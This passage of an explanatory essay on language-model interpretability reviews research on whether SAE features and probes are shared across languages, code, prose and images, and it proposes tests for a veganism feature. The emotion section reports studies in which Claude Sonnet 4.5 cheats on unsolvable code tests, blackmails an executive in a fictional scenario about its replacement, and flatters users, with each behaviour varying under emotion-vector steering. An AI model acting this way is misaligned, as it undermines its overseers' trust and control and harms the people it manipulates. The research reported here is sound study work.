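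Other results would lead to other readings:

| Where the feature is active | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Vegan food in all three languages, but not leather or farming | A narrow concept, shared between languages |
| All four subjects, but only in English | A wide link within one language |
| Only passages with "vegan", "vegano" or "비건" | A word and its translations |
| All four subjects, plus the cattle and leather controls | The topic of using animals, whatever the attitude to it |
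| All four subjects, plus the allergy recipes | Avoiding animal products for any reason |
| All four subjects, with or without the word, and few controls | The reason that connects them |

The last result would be the best evidence that a single feature links the ideas, but only an intervention such as steering could show whether the model uses that feature. The opposite result would not rule out a link, since several features together could represent it.

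The same passages would also show whether the label or the promoted tokens better describe the Llama leather feature. If the label is right, the feature should activate on the objections to wool but mostly not on the guide to tanning. If the promoted tokens describe it better, the pattern should be reversed.

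## Do the same features respond in different languages?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is the simplest evidence that a feature can respond in different languages. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in brackets. In all six sentences, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

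Shared spelling can't explain this, because the Greek sentence spells out the English name by its sound, the Russian one translates it, and the Japanese and Korean ones do both. But the researchers offered the result only as a basic check on sensitivity, and every sentence in the check was about the bridge. The check doesn't show whether the feature would stay inactive on other text, such as a Korean article about a different suspension bridge. This is a reasonable concern because *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

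A landmark is an especially easy case across languages because encyclopedias everywhere repeat the same few facts about it, giving a model many chances to link its names. Veganism is harder because languages divide up the subject differently. Korean has borrowed the word "vegan" as 비건, but the older word 채식주의 also covers people who eat eggs and cheese. A Korean page about Buddhist temple food might describe a meal without meat or fish, use neither word, and give a religious reason. A feature could pass the Wikipedia test for a bridge and still fail on material like this.

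### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested something more abstract in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so that the next word had to be the answer. They then made an attribution graph for each prompt, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.

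The three graphs were similar. In each one, the model combines an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. In the French prompt, for example, the word "contraire" is split into several tokens, which the model first assembles into features for opposites that are active in many languages. Other multilingual features represent smallness. Together, these features activate others that promote words for "large". Separately, the model tracks the language with features for an opening quotation mark in French text and for the start of a French document. These favour the French word for "large" over the English or Chinese one.

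The researchers found 27 features in the parts of the graphs they had labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) influenced the answer enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less important features. A feature can evidently be active in three languages but matter to the answer in only one or two of them, so counting active features suggests more sharing than counting influential ones.

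To check that the shared features really did the work, Lindsey and colleagues swapped each of the three ingredients in turn.

| Ingredient | Where they intervened | What they put in | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the last token | "Synonym" features from an English prompt, in place of "opposite" features | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
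| Operand | Early features, at the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot", in place of size features | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | First few layers, at the last token | Features that detect a different language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English text, yet they worked when inserted into a French or Chinese computation, and the answer still came out in French or Chinese. If the model handled each language separately, features from English shouldn't work in the other two. This result is therefore stronger evidence of shared features than finding the same features active on three prompts.

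To turn opposites into synonyms, however, the researchers had to set the "synonym" features to six times their normal strength. A setting that high could change the answer in ways that the model's ordinary processing doesn't. The answer changed at about the same point in all three languages, roughly four times normal strength. This is reassuring, because the English features would presumably have needed less strengthening in English if they fitted English better.

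The operand swap shows only that some of what the model computes about "small" is shared across languages, and the rest may not be. Many features seemed to respond just to the word "small" or "hot", and the researchers picked the ones with the most influence on the answer. The graphs also omit a crucial step, because the features for opposites get from "small" to "large" largely by changing where the model's attention goes, which this method can't trace. The prompts that Lindsey and colleagues describe are successes, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

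### Measuring overlap on translated paragraphs

"Small" is a very common word with a close match in most languages, so the result might not extend to ordinary writing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and compared the features that each version activated. If $A$ is the set of features active anywhere in one version and $B$ is the set active anywhere in the other, their measure is the number of shared features divided by the number of all active features:

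$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an English paragraph about giving up leather boots activates 400 features in one layer, its Chinese translation activates 350, and 150 features are active on both. That makes 400 + 350 − 150 = 600 different features in total, so the overlap is 150/600, or 25%. The shared features make up 43% of those active on the Chinese version, but the overlap is a stricter measure because every unshared feature in either language lowers it.

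Even unrelated texts share some features, such as those for commas or the ends of sentences. If a Chinese paragraph about tax law also activates 350 features, and 50 of them are active on the English paragraph about boots, the overlap is 50/700, or about 7%. The gap between 25% and 7% is the evidence for shared meaning. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of comparison, with unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as their baseline.

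"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more. This makes sense, since the early layers have to process the characters of a particular language and the last layers have to produce them. Languages also shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The increase was largest for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet, which is evidence against the sharing coming mostly from similar spelling. Two models aren't enough to establish that size caused the increase.

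The measure also ignores how strongly a feature responds and where in the text it does so, so a feature that is active on "boots" in English and on a comma in Chinese counts as shared. Machine translations may stay close to the structure of the English, which would raise the overlap above what a native Chinese writer's paragraph would produce.

The baseline is a bigger problem, at least for an idea like veganism. Unrelated paragraphs differ from the original in topic as well as meaning. A translation could therefore share more features with the original than they do just because both versions are about boots, even if the model failed to represent the objection to leather. A harder test would compare the English paragraph with a Chinese one that is also about boots but covers something else, such as how to polish them.

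### Grammar across 23 languages

Grammatical concepts are in one respect a better test of abstraction than landmarks or sizes, because they don't have their own words. English usually marks the plural with an "s", and other languages use different endings or change other words in the sentence. A feature that responded to plurals in many languages would therefore not be responding to a word and its translations.

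Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in two open models of about eight billion parameters. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on text that was over 90% English, whereas Aya-23-8B was built to support 23 languages. For each grammatical concept and language, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's layer 16 activations whether the concept is present. They also trained SAEs on that layer, estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to each probe's output, and kept the 32 most influential features per probe.

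For some concepts, overlap between languages reached 50%, calculated as in the paragraphs above. At that level, two languages with 32 features each share about 21. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the languages that have it. Overlap was higher for concepts that occur in more of the languages, such as singular and plural. By comparison, the multilingual features for different grammatical concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average, and by 40.6% for masculine and singular, which many languages express with the same ending or pronoun.

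The two models showed largely similar overlap, despite their very different training data. A model can apparently develop shared grammatical features without training on a balanced mix of languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated the multilingual features in Llama 3, counting a feature as multilingual if it was among the top features for at least two languages. When they set all of these features to zero, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. When they removed only the most multilingual quarter, it fell to 64%, so the features shared by many languages account for nearly all of the effect. This matters because a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would also count as multilingual.

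Some of the fall was inevitable because the researchers had chosen these features for their influence on the same probes. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations. In a more independent test, the researchers changed a single multilingual feature while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to switch a sentence from present to past tense, for example, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. It didn't work for every concept, and some features with a large effect on the probes had much less effect on what the model wrote.

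The dictionaries may also be biased toward English. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on 250 million tokens of mainly English text, and many public SAEs were trained on a similar mix. A dictionary learned from English contains directions that are common in English. When it is applied to Korean, features for what the two languages share will be active, but anything specific to Korean may be lost in the reconstruction error. This would make a model look more multilingual than it is. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their SAEs also reconstructed text in other languages well. This reduces the concern but probably doesn't remove it, because failing to reconstruct a rare Korean concept would hardly change the average error.

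### Features for a single language

Other researchers have gone looking for language-specific features, and have found them. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, examined Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, using SAEs on the feed-forward part of every layer. For each feature, they measured $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it was active, for 15 languages. They turned these rates into proportions $q_k$ that add up to one, and calculated the entropy:

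$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k \qquad \text{where} \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

A low $H$ means the feature's activity is concentrated in few languages. With three languages, for example, a feature might be active on 40% of Korean tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Spanish tokens. The proportions are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and $H$ is about 0.64. $H$ would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, if the feature were equally active in all three languages, and zero if it were active only in Korean.

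A feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens, and in at least 98% of the example texts, in at least one language. It counted as specific to that language if it was active less than half as often in every other language. Out of about two million features, 540 qualified as language-specific, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were in roughly the same layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers.

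The 10% threshold excludes almost any feature for a particular subject, so 540 out of two million is not proof that nearly all features are shared. A feature for temple food that worked only in Korean, for example, would be active on far less than a tenth of Korean tokens, and this method would not have counted it. The 540 are features for things that occur throughout a language, such as its common endings and function words.

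Some of Andrylie and colleagues' labels are probably too narrow, describing only a feature's strongest activations, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. They describe Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai feature for the word "Thailand". But to pass the threshold, each of the Korean features had to be active on over 10% of Korean tokens, and King Sejong can't account for that many. One "Turkish" feature also responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

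Suppressing the features for a given language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language, though often less coherently. In some cases the model was writing computer code, and it switched the language of the comments and quoted text but kept the code itself in English. The features therefore seem to have changed the language while leaving much of the task unchanged.

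*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and larger models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran the same sentences through each model in ten languages and scored a feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the other nine. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 13788 averaged 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and 1.98 on Thai, with little or nothing on the rest. Its average over the nine languages other than Chinese was about 1.1, so its score for Chinese was about 15.4. In most languages, one feature scored far above all the others.

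Features that respond to one language track the language of the passage as well as the language of the word, so they do more than recognise characters. Deng and colleagues tested this by taking sentences that ended in a noun and replacing the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence activated the Spanish feature more, and the French or Korean feature less, than the same noun did on its own. The effect was larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

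Deng and colleagues also removed the top two features for each language, one layer at a time. This raised prediction errors far more in that language than in others. For French, removing both features together could raise errors considerably more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. Language specificity is still a matter of degree, since in six layers of Gemma 2 2B the feature ranked second for French was also one of the top two for Spanish.

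These results are consistent with the finding that meaning is shared. Both studies searched for features by their average activity over a whole language, which picks out features for the language itself. A model could have separate features for a text's meaning and its language, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to when it gives the opposite of "small". A counterexample would be a pair of veganism features, one active only in English and the other only in Korean. Neither study was designed to look for such a pair, which would require passages about veganism in both languages.

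Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the public feature whose tokens best fit the wider idea of veganism is in layer 20. Features that deep tend to be more tied to particular languages, so the layer 13 feature may well be better for a test in Korean, even though its label is narrower, covering only vegan and vegetarian food.

### When the model settles on a language

If content and language are separate, they may also become fixed at different points in the model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) investigates this with activation patching, which copies an activation vector from one run of a model into another to see what changes.

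Researchers looked for sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages but badly between another, such as well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt at a single layer, then let the model continue. If the translation improved, the copied vector might have carried the sentence's meaning, or only a general signal such as "write in English". To distinguish these, they repeated the test with a vector from a different sentence, which should help just as much if the vector carries only a general signal, but not if it carries the sentence's meaning.

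In Gemma-3-4B, an instruction to write in English came first. In pairs where the successful run was translating into English, copying the vector raised the translation score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. This score measures how closely the output matches the wording of a reference translation. A vector from the wrong sentence raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the vector supplied the language but nothing measurable about the sentence.

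The vectors first carried content one layer later. At layer 17, in pairs where both translations were into the same language, a vector from the right sentence improved the score by 1.8 points and one from the wrong sentence lowered it by 2.4. The same change appeared in a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy with a vector from the right question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Accuracy with a vector from the wrong question never rose much above the 25% expected from guessing.

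The choice of a particular language other than English came later still, mostly in layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in all three models:

| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The steps were less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over about four layers. The late stage was also hard to control. Patching switched at most 44% of outputs to the intended language when the two candidates were as different as Khmer and Chinese, and only 8% when they were Ukrainian and Russian.

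This seems to conflict with the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where swapping features in the first few layers was enough to change the language of the answer. In Gemma, patching the last token before layer 15 did almost nothing. The models differ, but the prompts may also explain the discrepancy. Qian and Scherrer's prompts named the target language and included five worked translations, so later layers could attend to those and restore the original language. The patched vectors show what information is available at the last token, but the model may have first computed it elsewhere.

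The researchers also tested whether SAE features could reproduce the switch to English. Adding the average difference between successful and failing runs was enough to cause the switch, so it behaves like a single direction. In layer 15 of Gemma, the 50 most relevant features captured only about 48% of that direction, compared with 80% two layers earlier. Copying whole vectors put 76 to 97% of outputs into English, but adding and removing the features they had identified left the figure between 0 and 5%, the same as with no intervention.

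The result was reversed for closely related languages. Fifty features captured over 90% of the difference between Swedish and Norwegian, for example, but changing the features the researchers had identified did not switch the language. Poor reconstruction is an unlikely explanation for the Gemma results, because the SAEs reproduced the activations closely. The Llama SAEs were too inaccurate for the test to be worth running. The Gemma result suggests that a direction can strongly affect the output but barely show up in the dictionary, so someone studying a concept through its features could miss it. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that a different dictionary might still capture it.

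### Is the shared space neutral, or closest to English?

Most large models learn mainly from English, so researchers disagree about whether the features these models share between languages are neutral or are English concepts reused for other languages. Lindsey and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models privilege English. They read *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, as taking a middle position, that the representations are multilingual but closest to English.

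The evidence for that middle position comes from the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through a model into words as if it had already reached the last layer. When prompts are in other languages, the words it produces from the middle layers tend to be English. Deng and colleagues object that the logit lens often has large errors except in the last few layers, because activations in the middle of a model are distributed differently from those at the end. They also cite Zhong and colleagues (2024), who found that models given further training in Japanese appeared to use both Japanese and English in their middle layers. This suggests that the role of English in those layers depends on the training data.

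The Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs suggest another reason for caution when the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Other languages relied more on extra features for saying a particular word in a particular language. A feature could thus be equally active in English, French and Chinese, and the logit lens would still show an English word, because the feature's strongest direct connection is to English. Seeing English in the middle layers therefore doesn't establish that the model has first translated a Chinese prompt into English.

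The same reasoning applies to the veganism features in Gemma-2-2B, whose top promoted tokens are all English. These features could respond only to English, or they could be multilingual features in a model that writes English by default. Telling which is true requires testing them on text in other languages.

Qian and Scherrer's results fit this account reasonably well. The English signal they found in the middle layers appears before the content does, and in Gemma and Qwen a vector from an unrelated sentence supplies it as well as one from the right sentence. The signal looks like a default setting for the output rather than the sentence's meaning expressed in English. They tested only base models, and training a model as an assistant could change this default.

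On balance, there is strong evidence, from different methods in four models, that English is the default language for output. The evidence that models think in English words is much weaker. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model's common language may consist of concepts instead of English words, but they expect those concepts to be biased towards their meanings in English. That bias is harder to detect than a default output language because it affects where one concept stops and the next begins, and two languages can activate the same feature even when its boundaries come from only one of them.

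Korean Buddhist temple food would be a good test of this. It traditionally leaves out garlic and onions as well as meat, a grouping that the English word "vegan" doesn't capture. If a model had a feature for that grouping that was active in both Korean and English, the two languages would share a concept that didn't come from English. If only a feature for vegan food responded, the model would be fitting a Korean practice into an English category, and a high overlap score between the two languages would not reveal this.

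## Do the same features respond to examples, abstract discussion and images?

A translation changes the words of a text but keeps nearly everything else. An English article on Korean temple food and its Korean translation mention the same dishes in the same order, with the same prices and much the same punctuation, so a feature could respond to both for reasons that have little to do with meaning. A temple recipe, an essay on why monks don't eat meat and a photograph of the meal have far less in common. The recipe and the essay may not share any content words, and the photograph has no words.

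If one feature responds to examples, abstract discussion and images of a concept, shared wording can't be the reason, but the feature could still reflect how often these kinds of content appear together. Programming forums, for example, show faulty code and then explain the fault, and vegan cookbooks explain veganism and then give recipes. A model could learn these associations without representing what makes the code faulty or the recipe vegan. The most informative experiments therefore use invented examples, or change one small detail that decides whether the concept applies.

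### Errors in code

The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good example of how to investigate this question. It responds to bugs in three programming languages but not to typos in English prose. One of the languages is Scheme, which looks quite unlike Python because it puts the operator before the numbers. Templeton and colleagues put the same misspelling, "rihgt", in a function that should add two variables and in a set of walking directions ("turn rihgt"), and only the code activated the feature.

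The feature also responded to faults that involved no misspelling, such as telling a function to repeat a message −1 times. Texts that activated it in the researchers' dataset included attempts to add a word to a number, a claim that 1 equals 2, and programs that ended with an error code. These examples have no obvious spelling or syntax in common.

The researchers then changed the feature's strength to see how the model's output changed.

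| Code in the prompt | Setting | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A correct function, asked to add 1 and 2 | 3 times the feature's maximum | An invented error message |
| The same function with the misspelt variable | −5 times the maximum | 3, the answer that correct code would give |
| The misspelt function, with an extra Python input prompt at the end | −5 times the maximum | The function again, spelt correctly |

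According to the invented message, Python could not add two whole numbers, which it can. The second result is the most informative because the model wrote the answer that the code would have given without the bug. If lowering the feature only made error messages less likely, the model could have written almost anything other than an error message. The third result depended on the exact form of the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge. Even *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, which objects to naming features after their strongest examples, singles out this feature for praise.

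Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the code error feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds. Their tests use code that contains errors, but no essays about debugging. The results therefore show that the feature responds to varied examples of errors, but not that it also responds to discussion of them.

### What a function does

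An addition feature in the same dictionary comes closer to ruling out the explanation that a feature responds to different things only because they often appear near the same words. It responds to the name of a function that adds numbers, whatever the name is. For example, it is active on "bar", a placeholder name in programming, when the code defines "bar" as a function that adds, but not when the code defines it as one that multiplies.

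In a harder version, the code defines "foo" to add and "goo" to multiply, then defines "bar" as a function that calls one of them. The feature is active on "bar" only when "bar" calls "foo". The two programs differ by a single letter, and both contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so neither the symbols nor the names can explain the difference in activation. The model must have combined two definitions to work out what "bar" does.

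Setting the feature to five times its maximum changed how the model described code that didn't add. Asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

The feature is abstract in a fairly narrow sense. It responds to what a function does, even when the function does it indirectly, but all the published examples are code. Templeton and colleagues don't report whether it responds to addition outside code, such as a waiter adding up a bill.

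### Vulnerable code and writing about vulnerabilities

A third feature does connect examples with discussion. It responds to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract writing about such vulnerabilities. The way the researchers found it makes this more convincing. They took a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart from the features active on each, then looked for features that helped. The search used only code, so it did not select for a response to discussion. (They may still have chosen to write about this feature because its examples were interesting.)

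Setting the feature to five times its maximum made the model write vulnerable code. In a C program that copies the phrase "Hello, World!", the unmodified model reserved 14 bytes of memory, enough for 13 characters and the marker that ends the text. The steered model reserved only 13, so the copy ran one byte past the end. The steered model also left out the line that releases the memory.

A feature that responds to both examples and discussion of a concept is less useful for telling them apart. If a feature for unsafe code is active, the model may be writing unsafe code or reading a newspaper article about hackers. A veganism feature that responded to both vegan menus and essays about veganism would be good evidence that the model links the two, but its activity alone wouldn't show whether a particular dish was vegan.

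### Images, with a dictionary learned from text

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts both text and images, and the same SAE can process its activations for either. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but some features also responded to images. The vulnerability feature was active on images of people getting past security measures. A separate feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery concealing a USB drive.

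The SAE was trained only on text, so the model must already have represented pictures and related words in similar directions. An SAE trained on captioned pictures might have learned to group them itself. But an SAE trained on text can't be expected to contain features for purely visual properties, just as one trained mainly on English may lack features for Korean. The result shows that text and images share some features, but it can't show how much of the model's representation of an image is not shared with text.

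Many images strongly activated the same group of features regardless of what they showed, so the researchers filtered these out by excluding every feature that was also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top remaining feature was the bridge feature, followed by two that respond to places in San Francisco and to San Francisco phone numbers. A photograph of a bridge doesn't normally contain a phone number, so at least some of the response to an image reflects things associated with the subject rather than what is visible.

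Words in the picture could also explain the response. The backdoor feature also responded to advertisements for keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types), and advertisements usually contain text. A photograph without any text would be a cleaner test.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) have since applied transcoders and attribution graphs to models that take both images and text. They report circuits that support associations between the two, which they tested by steering features and patching circuits. This adds evidence about how the model computes, which a list of pictures that activate a feature can't provide.

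### Eyes in prose, typed characters and drawing code

Pictures can also be made of text, either as ASCII art, which arranges typed characters, or as SVG, which is code that describes circles, curves and other shapes. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested whether features for parts of a face respond to these formats as well as to prose. Claude drew smiley faces in both formats, and the researchers deleted every comment or description that could identify the drawing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the eyes in both the ASCII and SVG faces, and on prose about eyes in several languages.

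An "@" in the ASCII drawing looks a little like an eye, but the line for an eye in SVG gives only the position, size and colour of a circle, which could also be a wheel. The feature responded to that line only if an earlier one had drawn the larger circle of the face. When the researchers moved the eyes before the rest of the face in the code, the response disappeared, even though the finished picture would contain the same shapes. In the ASCII version, a single underscore, some slashes for a forehead and two "@" signs were enough context for the feature to respond.

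The same dependence on order appeared in a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model. In an SVG dog drawn by a person, no nose feature responded to the nose, because its line of code came before the eyes. Moving that line after the eyes produced a response. In a dog drawn by Claude, moving the mouth's curves away from the eyes in the code made the mouth feature respond most to the dog's red collar. These features seem to reflect what the model can infer from the code so far, including wrong guesses.

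It is less clear how much the appearance of the shapes matters. Tarng and colleagues list the colour of the circles among the cues that affect the eye feature in Haiku, but later describe the features in both models as resilient to changes in colour.

They also changed drawings by adjusting features. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a similar one. While the model drew, they changed the strength of features that responded to ordinary sentences about a concept, such as "smile" or "cat". Turning down a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate settings, and did the same to the ASCII face. A feature that promotes the word "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Features that promote a word worked better for this than features that respond to one, which is a reason to test both kinds before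 concluding that a concept has no effect.

This is good evidence that a feature found in prose can also affect a drawing. But the researchers present it as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and nearly all of it concerns visible things such as eyes and cats. They leave open whether features for artistic style, for example, would behave the same way, and veganism is even harder to represent visually.

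### Chosen examples and limited transfer

Almost all the evidence so far comes from features that researchers picked because they were interesting and tested on examples they also picked. This evidence shows that some features respond to both examples and abstract discussion, or to images, but not how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues did use random samples when they compared features with neurons, but they measured how interpretable each feature was on the text that activated it, not what share of features respond in these ways. They write that features "often" connect concrete and abstract material, but call the observation very preliminary.

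The code error feature responds to many programming languages, but this may not be typical. The researchers selected a group of features for basic elements of Python syntax and tested them on other languages. Some of the features also responded to Java, which is fairly similar to Python, but not to Haskell, which is much less similar. The researchers suspected that more abstract features would be more likely to cover many languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found at the time.

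The failure with Haskell is partly due to how the researchers chose the features. A feature picked because it responds to a piece of Python syntax may have nothing to respond to in a language that lacks that syntax. The researchers had only one good example of broad transfer, which is more telling than the Haskell failure, though they don't describe a systematic search for others. A feature for veganism might respond broadly, like the code error feature, or it might respond only to the kind of writing in which a researcher found it, like the syntax features.

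### Emotions that the text doesn't name

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more systematic. It began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers instructed it to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances, and never to use the word or a direct synonym.

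The researchers recorded the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and averaged it. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_k$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main directions of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, but their main findings held without this step.

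These vectors come from averaging, not from an SAE. An SAE finds directions without being told what to look for, so a feature that matches a concept is a discovery. Averaging always produces a direction, even if the model has no single feature for the concept, and that direction could mix several features. The existence of a "desperate" vector is therefore not evidence of anything until the vector passes further tests. Templeton and colleagues got nothing interpretable from a similar method with one or two examples per concept, but averaging worked well with 1,200 stories per emotion.

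One test used 12 messages that a user might send, each suggesting an emotion without naming it. One described a daughter's first steps, and another described an eviction notice after 18 months without work. The researchers measured the emotion vectors just before the model's reply. The messages generally activated the vector for the intended emotion. Some messages did contain other emotional language. The one for "guilty" ends with "I feel terrible", and the one for "loving" mentions feeling grateful.

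A test with numbers avoids this problem. A user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) and want more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg, and the messages are otherwise identical. In early layers, the vectors showed no clear difference at the digit that changes. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the user sounds cheerful. Because both messages use the same emotional words, the difference has to come from what the dose means.

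In another pair of messages, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active throughout the party description in the "really good" version, so the earlier context changed how the model represented the same text.

The researchers also trained a different kind of probe to detect an emotion that a character has but may not express. On new dialogues of the kinds it had trained on, it chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. A probe can therefore do well on held-out examples without detecting the intended concept, if all the examples came from the same process.

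The original vectors passed the test on ordinary documents, and changing them affected what the model did:

- **Preferences.** The researchers had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.
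- **Cheating on code tests.** On seven programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector turned down and about 70% with it turned up.
- **Blackmail.** In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant facing replacement learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. This rose to 72% with more "desperate" and fell to zero with more "calm".
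- **Flattery.** More "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and less of them made it harsher.

The cheating result is the most relevant to abstraction, because a vector derived from stories about people changed how the model wrote code. Turning up the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, even though its reasoning showed no visible sign of desperation. The effects didn't always match the emotions' names. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, and turning "angry" up high made the model reveal the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

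Sofroniew and colleagues show that one direction can represent a concept across stories, users' messages and programming tasks. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. They did not set out to test abstract discussion, such as an essay on the nature of fear, and they studied only one model. Emotions may also be an especially favourable case, because predicting what people will do next in almost any story requires some representation of how they feel, while far less text depends on whether someone is vegan.

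### Equivalent evidence for veganism

Comparable evidence of a veganism feature would need at least a recipe, a leather advertisement, an essay on animal ethics and a photograph of a battery farm. If each is paired with an item that differs in one important respect, these four would test whether the feature responds for the right reason, while the passages and controls described earlier would measure how widely it responds.

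| Material | Partner | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe with oat milk, oil and maple syrup | The same recipe with honey in place of the syrup | The feature distinguishes vegan food from vegetarian food |
| An advertisement for a leather bag, after a sentence about a sister who gave up eggs and milk on principle | The same advertisement, but the sister has an allergy | The reason for a diet affects how the model represents leather |
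| An essay against keeping animals for food that never mentions vegans | An essay on how to breed them more efficiently | The feature responds to the objection as well as the topic |
| A photograph of hens in battery cages, with no text in it | A photograph of hens in a field | The feature responds to how the farm treats the animals |

A code error or a drawn eye is in a particular place, but a recipe is vegan because of what it leaves out. The model can't determine whether a recipe is vegan until the list of ingredients is complete, so a researcher should measure the feature after the last ingredient. Inactivity on an earlier ingredient, such as "flour", doesn't show that the feature fails to respond to vegan recipes.

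The advertisement needs its opening sentence because a leather advertisement doesn't express veganism on its own. A feature that responded to it without that sentence might only represent animal products. With the opening sentence, the advertisement's wording is the same in both versions, as with the anniversary party, so any difference in the feature's response must come from what the model has read about the sister.

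It would be best to choose the feature using only essays, so that its responses to the other three could count as evidence. One example of each would match the standard of the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, but matching the emotion study would take many, fixed in advance. Testing the photographs would require a different model, because Gemma-2-2B, which has the most promising public feature, accepts only text. Gemma 3 4B also accepts images, but the researcher would have to find a new candidate in a dictionary for that model, since feature 1538 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 1538 in another.

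## Does one feature link the ideas, or do several related features?

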